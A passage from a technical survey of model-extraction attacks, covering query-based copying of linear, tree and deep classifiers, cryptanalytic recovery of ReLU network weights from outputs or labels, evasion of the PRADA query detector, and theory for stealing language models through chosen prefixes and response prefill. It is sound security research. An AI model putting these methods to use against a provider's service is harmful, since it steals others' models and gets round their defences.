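This holds for every $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$, so the attacker has carried out an $\varepsilon$-extraction attack of complexity $q$ and confidence $1-\delta$. The attack takes no more computing time than the learner.

Conversely, an attacker who can win the extraction game is a learner with membership queries, so a query lower bound that holds for all such learners also holds for all such attackers.

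The proof depends on the server accepting any input, answering truthfully, and hosting a model from the class the attacker assumes. A provider could try to break any of these conditions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention a server that answers with a decision tree while the attacker tries to fit a halfspace, and they consider it unclear how effective constructed queries would be in that case.

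To test the reduction in practice, they trained linear classifiers on public data sets and attacked them with the ellipsoid method, implemented in about 50 lines of code. The largest classifier recognized handwritten digits from 64 inputs. The attack needed 900 queries, or nine cents at Amazon's price, to reach a geometric error of 0.0001, and never ran for more than two minutes. If the directions of the inputs were spread evenly, such a copy would disagree with the original on about three inputs in 100,000. An interface that returned exact scores would have revealed the model after 64 queries, so withholding the scores increased the number of queries needed about 14-fold.

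Lowd and Meek's older method, which searches along one feature at a time, did much worse on the same digits. It used 1,879 queries and ended with a geometric error of 0.665, which puts the copy's weights about 39° away from the original's. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the copy and the original would disagree on about 22% of them. On a breast cancer data set the method used over 900 queries, while the ellipsoid method reached a far smaller error with 400. The comparison is a little unfair, since Lowd and Meek did not design their method to minimize geometric error. Unlike the newer methods, though, theirs also needs more queries when a feature barely matters, because its query count grows with the logarithm of $1/a$, where $a$ is the smallest weight divided by the length of the weight vector.

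### Curved boundaries and trees

A kernel classifier compares an input with stored training examples and adds up weighted similarities, so its boundary can curve, and an attacker has no simple region of candidate boundaries to cut in half. Tramèr and colleagues attacked these models by training a copy, searching for points near the boundary with queries to the real service, and retraining. Each step of that search requires a query.

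Chandrasekaran and colleagues moved the search onto the attacker's machine. Their attack trains an initial copy of the target model on a few random inputs and their labels. It generates many random candidates, computes which one lies closest to the copy's decision boundary, and asks the target for that candidate's label only. It retrains the copy after each answer.

| Data | Queries, old search | Agreement or accuracy of copy | Queries, local search | Agreement or accuracy of copy |
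|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult (income) | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

By their count, the local search uses 5 to 224 times fewer queries. But on three of the four data sets, the copy it produced was worse by 2.9 to 4 percentage points. The last few points of accuracy tend to take the most queries, so the reduction in queries at equal quality is probably smaller there. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing methods at a fixed fidelity, which would show how large the reduction is.

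For decision trees the gain mostly disappears. The path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues used confidence values or identifiers to determine which leaf an input reached. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a replacement, importance-weighted active learning, that needs only labels. For each input in a random stream, it compares the tree that best fits the answers so far with the best alternative that would label this input differently. If the two fit almost equally well, the label is informative and the attacker requests it. Otherwise the attacker requests it only with some small probability $p$, and weights the answer by $1/p$ so that the skipped inputs don't bias the result.

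| Data | Path finding, queries | Labels only, queries | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak survey | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Happiness survey | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

The active method needed more queries on three of the four data sets, and about 13 times as many on the two largest attacks. The exception is the steak survey, where the copy is 21 percentage points more accurate than the tree it is supposed to copy, so the two must disagree on at least 21% of the test inputs. The copy might still be useful to a thief, but its fidelity to the original tree is poor.

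Even 250,000 queries would have cost only about $25 at Amazon's price. For a related class, trees whose inputs are strings of bits, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to an older membership-query learner with a proved upper bound on queries that is polynomial in the number of bits, the size of the tree and $1/\varepsilon$. By the reduction, this learner is also an extraction attack, so hiding the leaves can't make such trees exponentially hard to copy.

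### When the inputs must look real

If the provider rejects inputs that no honest customer would send, the attacker can only choose from a pool of realistic inputs. Wang and Dughmi show how much this can matter with a two-dimensional example. Put 100 points on a circle and let the service accept only these. A straight line can separate any single point from the other 99. If the hidden classifier labels exactly one point positive, the attacker has to test points one at a time to find it, which takes 99 queries in the worst case.

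An attacker who can construct inputs can query points far outside the circle. The hidden line splits a much larger circle into roughly equal yes and no halves, so a binary search around that larger circle finds which way the line faces, and a second binary search finds how far the line is from the center. This reduces the number of queries from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

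Constructed inputs don't always help this much. If the label is yes only on one short interval of a line, a query outside the interval doesn't reveal which direction the interval is in. Finding an interval of length 0.01 can take about 100 queries, whether or not the attacker can construct inputs. Binary search works on thresholds because every answer, yes or no, eliminates a large share of the candidates.

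Sharma asks when a pool can match constructed queries for halfspaces through the origin. The pool has to satisfy two conditions. No hyperplane through the origin may have positive probability, and real inputs must occur near every direction or its opposite. Then

$$O\!\left(n\log^3 n\,\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

labels suffice, about as few as with constructed queries. The reason is that an attacker who wants to ask about some artificial input can ask about a real one that points in nearly the same direction.

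The number of unlabeled inputs that Sharma's method looks through grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when directions are uniformly distributed. In three or more dimensions, for any number of unlabeled inputs the attacker fixes in advance, some distribution that satisfies both conditions still requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. A filter against artificial inputs may therefore leave the number of queries almost unchanged and still make the attack harder, because the attacker needs a much larger collection of realistic inputs. For deep classifiers, too, the attacker's data seems to matter more than cleverly chosen queries.

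### Deep classifiers

Nobody can compute the version space of a deep neural network. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the effect of one query on this space very complicated to analyze and leave it to future work. Practical attacks instead use the copy to choose queries, picking the inputs that are hardest for it to classify.

*ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on six classifiers, three for images and three for text. The attacker had no data from the classifiers' own domains, and instead used 120,000 unlabeled photos from ImageNet, a large public collection, for the image models and 89,000 samples of Wikipedia text for the text models. The attack first queries a random batch, trains a copy on the labels, and uses the copy to choose the next batch from the rest of the pool. The main experiments ran ten rounds. The service returned only the top label, and the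 copy had the same architecture as the original.

They compared random choice with several strategies. One picks the inputs on which the copy's predicted probabilities are most evenly spread. Another, K-center, avoids redundant queries by picking inputs whose predictions differ most from those of inputs already used. For images, a third picks the inputs that need the smallest change to move into another class, and a fourth combines this with K-center. The table gives the agreement between copy and original on the original's test data.

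| Original trained on | Random choice, 30,000 queries | Best strategy, 30,000 queries | Whole public pool | 100,000 noise inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 20.6% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 76.8% | 78.4% | 85.0% | 10.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 83.8% | 86.7% | 93.7% | 45.5% |
| Movie review sentences (MR) | 82.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 75.8% |
| Full movie reviews (IMDB) | 79.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% | 53.2% |
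| News (AG News) | 84.2% | 87.0% | 90.1% | 35.5% |

Pal and colleagues correctly emphasize that random choice was never the best method on any data set, but the gain over it is between 0.8 and 3.7 points. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of active learning, because the column reports the best strategy, chosen after the results were known. On CIFAR-10, random choice with 5,000 more labels beat the best strategy at three of the four budgets where the results allow the comparison. With only 10,000 queries, three of the four strategies did worse than random choice.

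Unlike for halfspaces, disagreement here does not fall exponentially with the number of queries. The copy of the CIFAR-10 model made with K-center disagreed with the original on 36% of test inputs after 10,000 queries. If the decline were exponential, tripling the queries would cube that rate, giving about 5% after 30,000. The measured disagreement after 30,000 queries was 22%.

Access to the full list of probabilities raised agreement on CIFAR-10 from 64% to 77% at 10,000 queries, a bigger gain than any selection strategy gave. The kind of input also mattered far more than the choice among inputs of one kind. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 noise images gave 10.6% agreement, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while 10,000 random photos gave 63.8%. The original rarely assigns some of its labels to noise, so the copy never learns them.

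Natural photos can also help an attacker avoid detection. Pal and colleagues tested their attack against PRADA, a detector that looks for unnatural patterns in the distances between a customer's queries. PRADA detected an earlier attack, which modified images to make its queries, after 380 queries on CIFAR-10, but it did not detect theirs in 30,000.

A later test makes the case for active selection look even weaker. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) reran two of the ACTIVETHIEF strategies with 30,000 queries against four image classifiers, this time with a pool of 1.2 million ImageNet photos. The strategy based on spread-out probabilities did worse than random choice on all four. K-center did about as well as random choice, between 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better.

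Their own method did better. It trains five networks of different designs on the same answers and queries the inputs on which they disagree. This resembles the halving algorithm more than relying on a single copy does, since five networks that fit the same answers are a crude sample of the version space. Combined with K-center, the method beat random choice by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 13.3 points on a set of bird photos. Some of this gain may come from using a majority vote of the five networks as the copy, rather than from better queries.

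*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) questions how much an attacker gains from model extraction. The literature commonly claims or presumes that extraction saves on both data and labels compared with training from scratch. The paper finds that access to in-distribution data, meaning inputs like those the victim was trained on, affects an attack's success more than other factors, including the policy for choosing queries. An attacker who already has such data uses the victim mostly as a labeling service and saves the cost of the labels, which may be small if most of the expense was in the data.

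The ACTIVETHIEF numbers mostly support this, since changing the inputs has a much larger effect than choosing among them. But in-distribution data is not always necessary. ImageNet photos, which look nothing like handwritten digits, were enough to copy the digit classifier with 97% agreement, and the random word sequences copied the model for movie review sentences with 76% agreement. Easy tasks seem to tolerate out-of-distribution data, and the finding probably matters most for hard tasks and for domains where public data is scarce, such as medical images.

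Data for these attacks may also be getting easier to obtain. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tested attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. It used 180 setups for each classifier, varying the copy's architecture, the strategy for choosing queries, the number of queries (from 1,000 to 45,000) and the source of the data. The attacker had either the original training images, similar images from another collection, or artificial images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The attack with artificial images was effective with fewer queries than the original had training images. It matched earlier attacks that had no real data and used about a hundred times as many queries. Scarce data therefore protects a provider less where a generator can imitate it.

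Oliynyk and colleagues also found that copies reproduce the original's correct answers far better than its mistakes, so more accurate models are easier to copy with high fidelity. This matters little to a thief who wants a working product, but the copy is least reliable for a fraudster who wants to know where the original goes wrong.

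## Recovering neural networks piece by piece

The attacks on deep classifiers in the last section trained a copy to imitate the original's answers. When the original consists of ReLU units, an attacker can sometimes calculate its weights instead. Such a unit, or neuron, is active when the weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset is positive. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. A network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons takes a weighted sum of their outputs:

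$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(a_i \cdot x + b_i,\, 0).$$

As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, every term is either a weighted sum or zero, so the network behaves like the linear models that an attacker can solve with a few equations. Neuron $i$ switches where $a_i \cdot x + b_i = 0$, which is a point with one input, a line with two, and a hyperplane in general. The function therefore consists of flat pieces that meet in creases, and each crease is caused by a neuron. The position of the crease gives the neuron's weights and offset up to a common factor, and the sharpness of the bend shows how much the neuron's output contributes.

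### One input and two neurons

Suppose the hidden network is

$$f(x) = 2\max(x-1,\,0) - 3\max(3-x,\,0).$$

The attacker knows that the network has two neurons but knows none of its parameters. Two queries close together give the slope at any point. The slope is 3 at −10, 3 at 0 and 2 at 10, so it changes somewhere between 0 and 10. At 5 the slope is 2, and at 2.5 it is 5. Two neurons can produce at most three pieces, and the attacker has now seen three different slopes, so there are no other pieces to find.

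The same queries give the formula on each piece: $3x-9$ on the left, $5x-11$ in the middle and $2x-2$ on the right. The kinks are where neighboring lines meet, at $x=1$ and $x=3$. The slope rises by 2 at the first kink and falls by 3 at the second. Since $2\max(x-1,0)$ and $\max(2x-2,0)$ are the same function, the attacker can fix the absolute value of each inner weight at 1 and assign the whole change of slope to the outer weight.

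The sign of the inner weight is still unknown. The kink at 1 could come from $\max(x-1,0)$, which is active to the right of it, or from $\max(1-x,0)$, which is active to the left. Both raise the slope by the same amount. The slope at the far left of the line shows which neurons are active on the left, because only those neurons contribute there. It would be 0 if neither neuron were active, −2 if only the first were, 3 if only the second were, and 1 if both were. It is 3, so the first neuron is active to the right of its kink and the second to the left, which completes the recovery of the network in ten queries.

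With more than one input, the gradient replaces the slope. When a path crosses neuron $i$'s crease, the gradient changes by $w_i a_i$ or $-w_i a_i$, depending on the direction of the crossing, so one crossing reveals all of that neuron's weights up to scale and sign. If the interface returns only values, measuring the gradient at a point takes $d+1$ queries for $d$ inputs.

### Guarantees for one and two hidden layers

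Milli and colleagues prove that this procedure works for networks without offsets. Their algorithm searches along a random line, which crosses every crease exactly once. A binary search compares the gradients at the ends and middle of an interval and keeps a half whose end gradients differ, until the interval is so short that it probably contains only one crease. The algorithm then moves on to the next crease. The search could fail if two creases crossed the line at almost the same point, or if one crossed it very far out, and the proof bounds the probability of these cases.

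To find the signs, the algorithm writes down both versions of every neuron, one active on each side of the crease, and gives each version an unknown coefficient. Then $2h$ further queries produce $2h$ linear equations, whose solution shows which version is real. For 100 neurons, that means 200 queries instead of a search through $2^{100}$ combinations of signs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the copy equals the original on every input after

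$$O\!\left(dh\log\frac{h}{\delta}\right)$$

queries for values. The theorem assumes that no neuron's list of weights is a combination of the others' lists. This rules out any network with more hidden neurons than inputs.

Without such an assumption, binary search can fail completely. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give the example

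$$F(x) = \max(x-a,0) + \max(x-a-r,0) - \max(2x-2a-r,0).$$

This function is zero everywhere except for a small bump of width $r$ that starts at $a$. The slope is zero at both ends of the line and almost certainly in the middle, so these slopes don't show which half contains the bump. Finding a bump of width 0.001 between 0 and 1 takes about a thousand queries, as with the short interval of yes answers in the last section. No learner can recover every such network exactly with a fixed number of queries, because the bump can always be narrower.

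But a copy that misses a narrow bump is rarely wrong, and Chen, Klivans and Meka's theorem guarantees only a small average error. It covers any network with one hidden layer, including those with more neurons than inputs. If the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution (each input drawn independently from the bell curve), their algorithm outputs a network whose mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and offsets, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

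The algorithm cuts a random line into short equal intervals and treats the difference in gradient between any two of them as a candidate neuron. Linear regression then finds the combination of candidates that best fits the answers. The hard part of the proof is handling neurons whose creases lie too close together to separate. Chen, Klivans and Meka show that this happens only within clusters of similar neurons, and that a much smaller network can replace each cluster.

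When this result was published, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm that does the same from random examples. Several lower bounds, which hold for restricted kinds of algorithm or under hardness assumptions, suggest that none exists. Choosing the inputs therefore seems to make an otherwise infeasible computation feasible.

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, return to exact copies. For one hidden layer of any width, their algorithm needs

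$$O\!\left(h\log\frac{1}{\rho} + hd\right)$$

queries, where $\rho$ measures how far the network is from certain degenerate arrangements, such as two pieces with the same formula. The bump is one of these, since the function is zero on both sides of it.

They avoid the problem of signs with the identity $\max(z,0) - \max(-z,0) = z$. Choosing the wrong version of a neuron changes the copy only by a weighted sum of the inputs, which the attacker can measure at the end and add back. In the toy network, an attacker who assumed that both neurons are active to the right of their kinks would get

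$$\hat f(x) = 3x - 9 + 2\max(x-1,0) - 3\max(x-3,0),$$

which equals $f$ everywhere.

Daniely and Granot call their condition mild because, for a network with $d$ inputs, adding a random number between $-2^{-d}$ and $2^{-d}$ to every weight makes the network satisfy it with probability at least $1-2^{-d}$. For 100 inputs, though, $2^{-d}$ is about $10^{-30}$, and double-precision numbers have only about 16 significant digits. A search that depends on such small differences needs an interface that gives exact answers.

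Their second theorem covers networks with two hidden layers. First-layer creases are straight, but a second-layer neuron takes its input from the first layer, so its crease bends wherever it crosses a first-layer crease. This difference lets the attacker tell the layers apart. The attacker can then recover the first layer, simulate it, and treat its outputs as the inputs of a smaller network.

This theorem requires that the first layer have no more neurons than there are inputs, and that the part of the network above it respond to a small change in any first-layer output. Most networks meet the second condition if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. When both conditions hold, the number of queries is polynomial. No comparable theorem covers deeper networks in general, and a later section explains why cryptography makes one unlikely.

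### Treating the network as a cipher

In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that model extraction is a cryptanalysis problem, cryptanalysis being the study of how to break ciphers. Like a deep network, a cipher alternates linear steps with nonlinear ones, and a cryptanalyst can learn about its secret key by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs. Their attack applied the same idea to ReLU networks of any depth.

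The basic measurement is a second difference. At the toy network's first kink, $f(1.1) + f(0.9) - 2f(1) = 0.2$, and dividing by the step of 0.1 gives 2, the change of slope. At $x=2$, where there is no kink, the same calculation gives 0. In a larger network, the attacker collects many points on creases, measures second differences in many directions, and solves for a list of candidate weights at each point. Points that belong to the same neuron in the current layer give matching lists. The attacker groups these points, determines the signs, removes the layer and moves on to the next.

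Researchers describe the networks by their layer sizes, so an 80-40-20-1 network has 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and one output. It has 4,081 weights and offsets, and the 2020 attack recovered it with about 690,000 queries. The attack needed only polynomially many queries, but finding the signs could take exponential computing time.

In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed that obstacle. Their method moves the input both ways along the direction that changes one neuron's weighted sum the most. The ReLU passes the change on to later layers only on the neuron's active side, so the output usually moves more on that side. A majority vote over many points gives the sign. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* combined the 2020 and 2024 attacks into one that runs from start to finish on practical models.

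### From raw outputs to labels

These attacks need the network's numerical outputs. An attacker who sees only labels can still find the boundary between two classes, which also consists of flat pieces and bends wherever it crosses a neuron's crease. If the network has two input variables, each bend is a point on a crease, and two bends on the same first-layer neuron's crease determine the whole crease, which is a line.

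To find a bend, the attacker takes two inputs with different labels, uses binary search to find the boundary between them, and follows that boundary until it changes direction. The attacker then measures the boundary's tilt on each side of the bend, which takes a separate search for every input feature. Such attacks can at best produce a model that gives the same labels, since adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the labels.

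The first attack of this kind on ReLU networks, in 2024, took exponential time. In 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published one that they claimed takes time polynomial in the number of neurons and the depth. Their experiments used information from inside the network and did not run the whole attack on a trained network with labels alone. They also left out the running time of one step, in which the attacker compares every bend with every other to find those that come from the same neuron. They estimated that a simple version of this step would take weeks.

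Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that the 2025 attack is polynomial. The attack needs at least two bends for each neuron, and it looks for them from random starting inputs. If a neuron is active with probability $p$, two random inputs fall on opposite sides of its crease with probability $2p(1-p)$. For a neuron that is inactive on only one input in a million, this probability is about two in a million. When Ito and colleagues collected a million bends, each neuron's share was proportional to this probability.

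They then trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that was least often inactive and the one that was least often active. The probabilities of these rare states fell exponentially with depth, so an attacker who waits for the rarest neurons to switch needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth.

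Leaving neurons that are almost never active out of the copy changes almost nothing. A neuron that is almost always active, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, feeds every later layer. If the attacker leaves it out, the equations for the next layer lack a variable, and their solution is wrong. Ito and colleagues tested this by omitting one persistent neuron from the ninth layer and recovering the weights in the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but then it leveled off. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the width of the target network.

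Their remedy relies on the fact that a ReLU leaves its input unchanged while its neuron is active, so a persistent neuron passes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to the next layer. The creases of neurons in the next layer, which are easier to find, therefore depend on the persistent neuron's weights, and the attacker can solve for both layers together. In a test on three networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, the method recovered the weights almost exactly. When a layer has several persistent neurons, the method finds only combinations of their weights, but these produce the same outputs as long as all those neurons stay active.

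Whether label-only recovery is polynomial thus depends partly on what counts as a copy. With the remedy, a copy can be wrong on inputs where a persistent neuron switches off or a seemingly dead neuron switches on. If there are 20 such neurons, and each switches for at most one input in a million, the copy is right on at least 99.998% of inputs from the distribution used in the attack. The copy then has high fidelity but is not functionally equivalent to the original. A neuron that never switches for any input causes no error.

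Ito and colleagues measured the exponential growth for trained networks and for an attack that starts from Gaussian inputs, so it is also not a lower bound for every attacker. Another attacker might use the layers already recovered to find inputs where the rare neurons switch.

### The attacks of 2026

Finding the sign of each neuron remained the most awkward step with labels alone. The 2025 attack followed the decision boundary in both directions from a bend, on the assumption that the side where a later neuron switches sooner is probably the active one. This takes 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron and many extra queries.

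Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, need no extra queries to recover the neurons' signs. A neuron's own weights contribute to the tilt of the boundary only on the active side of a bend, so over many bends the alignment between the tilt and those weights varies more on that side. After correcting for distortion from earlier layers, their method found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 bends per neuron. The older method found 337 from the same bends, and guessing would give about 255. Both methods started with exact values for everything except the signs.

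They also ran a complete label-only attack on trained networks with 784 inputs, ten classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of random inputs, and the copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs. The figures do not measure how often the copies agree on images of handwritten digits. The experiment encountered no persistent neurons, so it did not test the remedy for them.

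By then, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had added a complete label-only attack of their own. Ito and colleagues point out that it targeted an untrained network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The network's designers had adjusted it so that every neuron was active about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to find.

In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sped up the grouping of bends. They calculated one approximate list of weights for each bend and looked for nearly parallel lists, instead of running a slow test on every pair of bends. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the older method. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone.

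A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. LeNet-5's two convolutional layers have only 2,550 different weights, and bends from different positions provide information about the same ones. The attacked version used max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighboring values and so adds creases where two values tie for largest.

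All of these attacks assumed that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption for fully connected networks that return raw outputs. The attack guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on. For each guess, it constructs two inputs, one meant to raise the weighted sum of a single neuron and the other to lower it, while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. If the guess is right, the output stays the same in one of the two cases, because the neuron is inactive there. If the guess is too low, the neurons the attacker missed also change, and the output changes both times.

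On the 80-40-20-1 network, this attack used about 560,000 queries, slightly fewer than the 2020 attack that knew the layer sizes. This version works only if no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it. A slower variant handled a 40-50-60-10 network, whose hidden layers get wider. Hiding the architecture therefore gives a provider of such a network very little protection.

The same seems to hold for convolutional networks. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reads the architecture from the zeros in the recovered weights. A neuron in a convolutional layer responds only to a small patch of the image, so all its other weights are zero. The patch size gives the kernel size, and the distance between patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. The method recovered the architecture of every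 network tested, from raw outputs or from labels. On one of them, recovering the architecture took only about 15% of the queries that the attack on the weights makes anyway. The paper also lists attacks on networks with other activation functions, including PReLU, which scales negative values by a trained factor instead of replacing them with zero.

The table compares some of these networks. The last column applies Amazon's old price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction.

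| Network | Weights and offsets | Interface returns | Recovered | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-40-20-1, 2020 attack | 4,081 | Raw outputs | Whole network | 690,000 | $69 |
| 784-64-64-10, Shen and colleagues | 55,050 | Raw outputs | Whole network, including layer sizes | 8.4 million | $840 |
| LeNet-5, Chen, Tang and colleagues | 2,550 weights in the convolutional layers | Labels | Convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | $210,000 |
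| Four hidden layers of 16, Ito and colleagues | 13,546 | Labels | All but rarely active neurons | 5.3 billion | $530,000 |
| Six hidden layers of 16, Ito and colleagues | 14,090 | Labels | All but rarely active neurons | 106 billion | $10.6 million |

A classifier of handwritten digits isn't worth half a million dollars, because anyone can train one on free data. Withholding the scores increased the number of queries needed to recover the weights far more here than for linear classifiers, where it grew about 14-fold. Nearly all the label-only queries in the last two rows went into finding bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend, so a method that found bends with fewer queries would reduce the total almost in proportion.

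Chen, Tang and colleagues tested a partial attack on a larger network, with 3,072 inputs and about 935,000 weights and offsets. They recovered the weights of the first layer and of 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, up to sign. To find the bends, they used gradients from inside the network, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

Even this network is tiny compared with a commercial language model. In the smaller LLaMA models, the final layer alone has 131 million weights. Language models also contain components that these attacks do not handle, such as attention, which lets the model combine information from different words. Many language models use smooth activation functions, which have no creases to search for.

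The attacks also assume that the server accepts any real numbers as input and computes with high precision. Small errors in one layer carry over into the next, and in 2025 Ito and colleagues still considered it an open question whether an attacker could reliably extract deep networks under realistic noise. Their later experiments showed that this is possible for networks with layers of 16 neurons. An image service that rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels would prevent the tiny steps that the attacks take across a crease. A chatbot accepts only whole tokens, so an attacker can't change its input by a small amount.

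## Language models that answer with samples of text

All the models discussed so far always give the same answer to the same input. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the service picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different texts. The attacker is therefore trying to copy a probability distribution over texts, and each answer is one draw from it.

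Repeating a query provides new information when the answer is sampled text, unlike when it is a fixed label, but the information accumulates slowly. Suppose a model begins its reply to some prompt with "yes" about half the time. Estimating that share to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 replies, and to within 0.001 about 960,000. Binary search for a threshold needs only three or four more queries for the same tenfold gain in precision. An attacker also cannot learn the model's distribution exactly, because a slightly different one could have produced the same replies. Theorems about sampled text therefore measure how close a copy is by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For example, a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart.

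A long reply gives the attacker one sample per token, but each sample follows a different prefix. After a few dozen tokens, the prefix is probably one that the model will never write again, so the attacker can't count what usually comes next. Extraction can then succeed only if what follows a few prefixes determines what follows all the others.

### Learning from chosen prefixes

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) prove that this works for a large class of models. Their learner makes conditional queries, which Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang introduced for this problem. Every text is $T$ tokens long. The learner chooses any prefix, meaning the first $t$ tokens of a text, and receives a continuation sampled from the model.

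The class consists of models with low rank. For each prefix length $t$, a model defines a table with one column for every prefix and one row for every continuation, where each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that prefix. The model has rank at most $S$ if each table contains $S$ columns such that every other column is a weighted sum of them.

One toy model of rank 2 writes only the letters H and T. It first secretly picks one of two coins with equal probability, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then flips that coin for every letter. After HH, the first coin is more likely, and the next letter is H with probability 13/17, or about 0.76. After TT, this probability is 4/17. After HT or TH, the two coins are equally likely, so the probability of any continuation is the average of its probabilities after HH and after TT. The columns for HH and TT therefore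 determine the other two. For prefixes of length 20, two columns still determine the rest, although there are about a million.

The toy model is a simple hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token and can change at random after each token. Any hidden Markov model with $S$ states has rank at most $S$. Learning these models from random texts alone seems computationally infeasible in general, so being able to choose prefixes matters here.

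For a model of rank $S$ with a vocabulary of $O$ tokens, Liu and Moitra's algorithm uses

$$\mathrm{poly}(S, O, T, 1/\eta)$$

conditional queries and about as much computing time, where poly stands for some polynomial. With probability at least $1-\eta$, it outputs a copy within total variation distance $\eta$ of the original. The copy can then write any number of texts without further queries. Kakade and colleagues had proved this only for models that meet an extra condition. The algorithm works as follows:

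1. To estimate the next-token probabilities after a prefix, send the prefix many times and count. Store the result and reuse it whenever the same prefix comes up, so that all the estimates belong to a single distribution. Multiplying them token by token gives the probability of any continuation.
2. For each length, let the model write many random prefixes. Their columns are far too long to store, so sample a limited number of continuations and keep only those entries, with weights that make up for the missing ones.
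3. Among these shortened columns, find at most $S$ from which nearly all the others follow as weighted sums with small weights. Store these $S$ prefixes with their next-token probabilities, and also the shortened columns for each of them and for each of them with one more token.
4. To write a text, keep a record of the current text's column as a weighted sum of stored columns. Use it to calculate the next-token probabilities and draw a token. Then express the new text's column as a weighted sum of the stored columns for the next length.

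In the toy model, a copy that has written HT records it as half HH and half TT. If the next letter is H, the new record is about 81% HHH and 19% TTT.

Liu and Moitra improve on the earlier work in the last step. The estimates are slightly wrong, and rewriting the column at each token can double the error, which would multiply it by about a thousand over ten tokens. The algorithm instead chooses the allowed weighted sum closest to its current estimate in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts draws from another. This choice never increases the copy's divergence from any distribution in the allowed set, and the true distribution lies in that set or very near it. The errors therefore add up over the length of the text instead of multiplying, but the copy must solve an optimization problem for every token it writes.

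If a commercial model met the theorem's conditions, returning only sampled text would not protect it. Some of these conditions only inconvenience an attacker. For example, the attack's complexity is polynomial in the vocabulary size. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and the square of 32,000 is about a billion.

The theorem also needs an interface that continues any prefix, including one that ends partway through the model's own reply. Some services offer this feature, called response prefill. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek supports it and that Anthropic removed it from its Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

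Low rank is the least realistic condition. If a model asked to repeat ten given tokens does so more than half the time, each such prompt has its own likely continuation, and no column for these prompts is a weighted sum of the others. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{45}$ such prompts, so the rank is at least that large, and a bound that is polynomial in the rank is useless. The hidden width that Carlini and colleagues measured is much smaller, but it limits the logits of the next token, and the softmax formula that turns logits into probabilities does not preserve weighted sums.

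Such requests are rare in text that a model writes unprompted, so a low-rank model might still imitate that text well. But the theorem's guarantee also covers only unprompted text. A copy can be close to the model in total variation distance on that text and still go badly wrong after a rare prefix, which a customer's question may well be.

### When the learner also holds the weights

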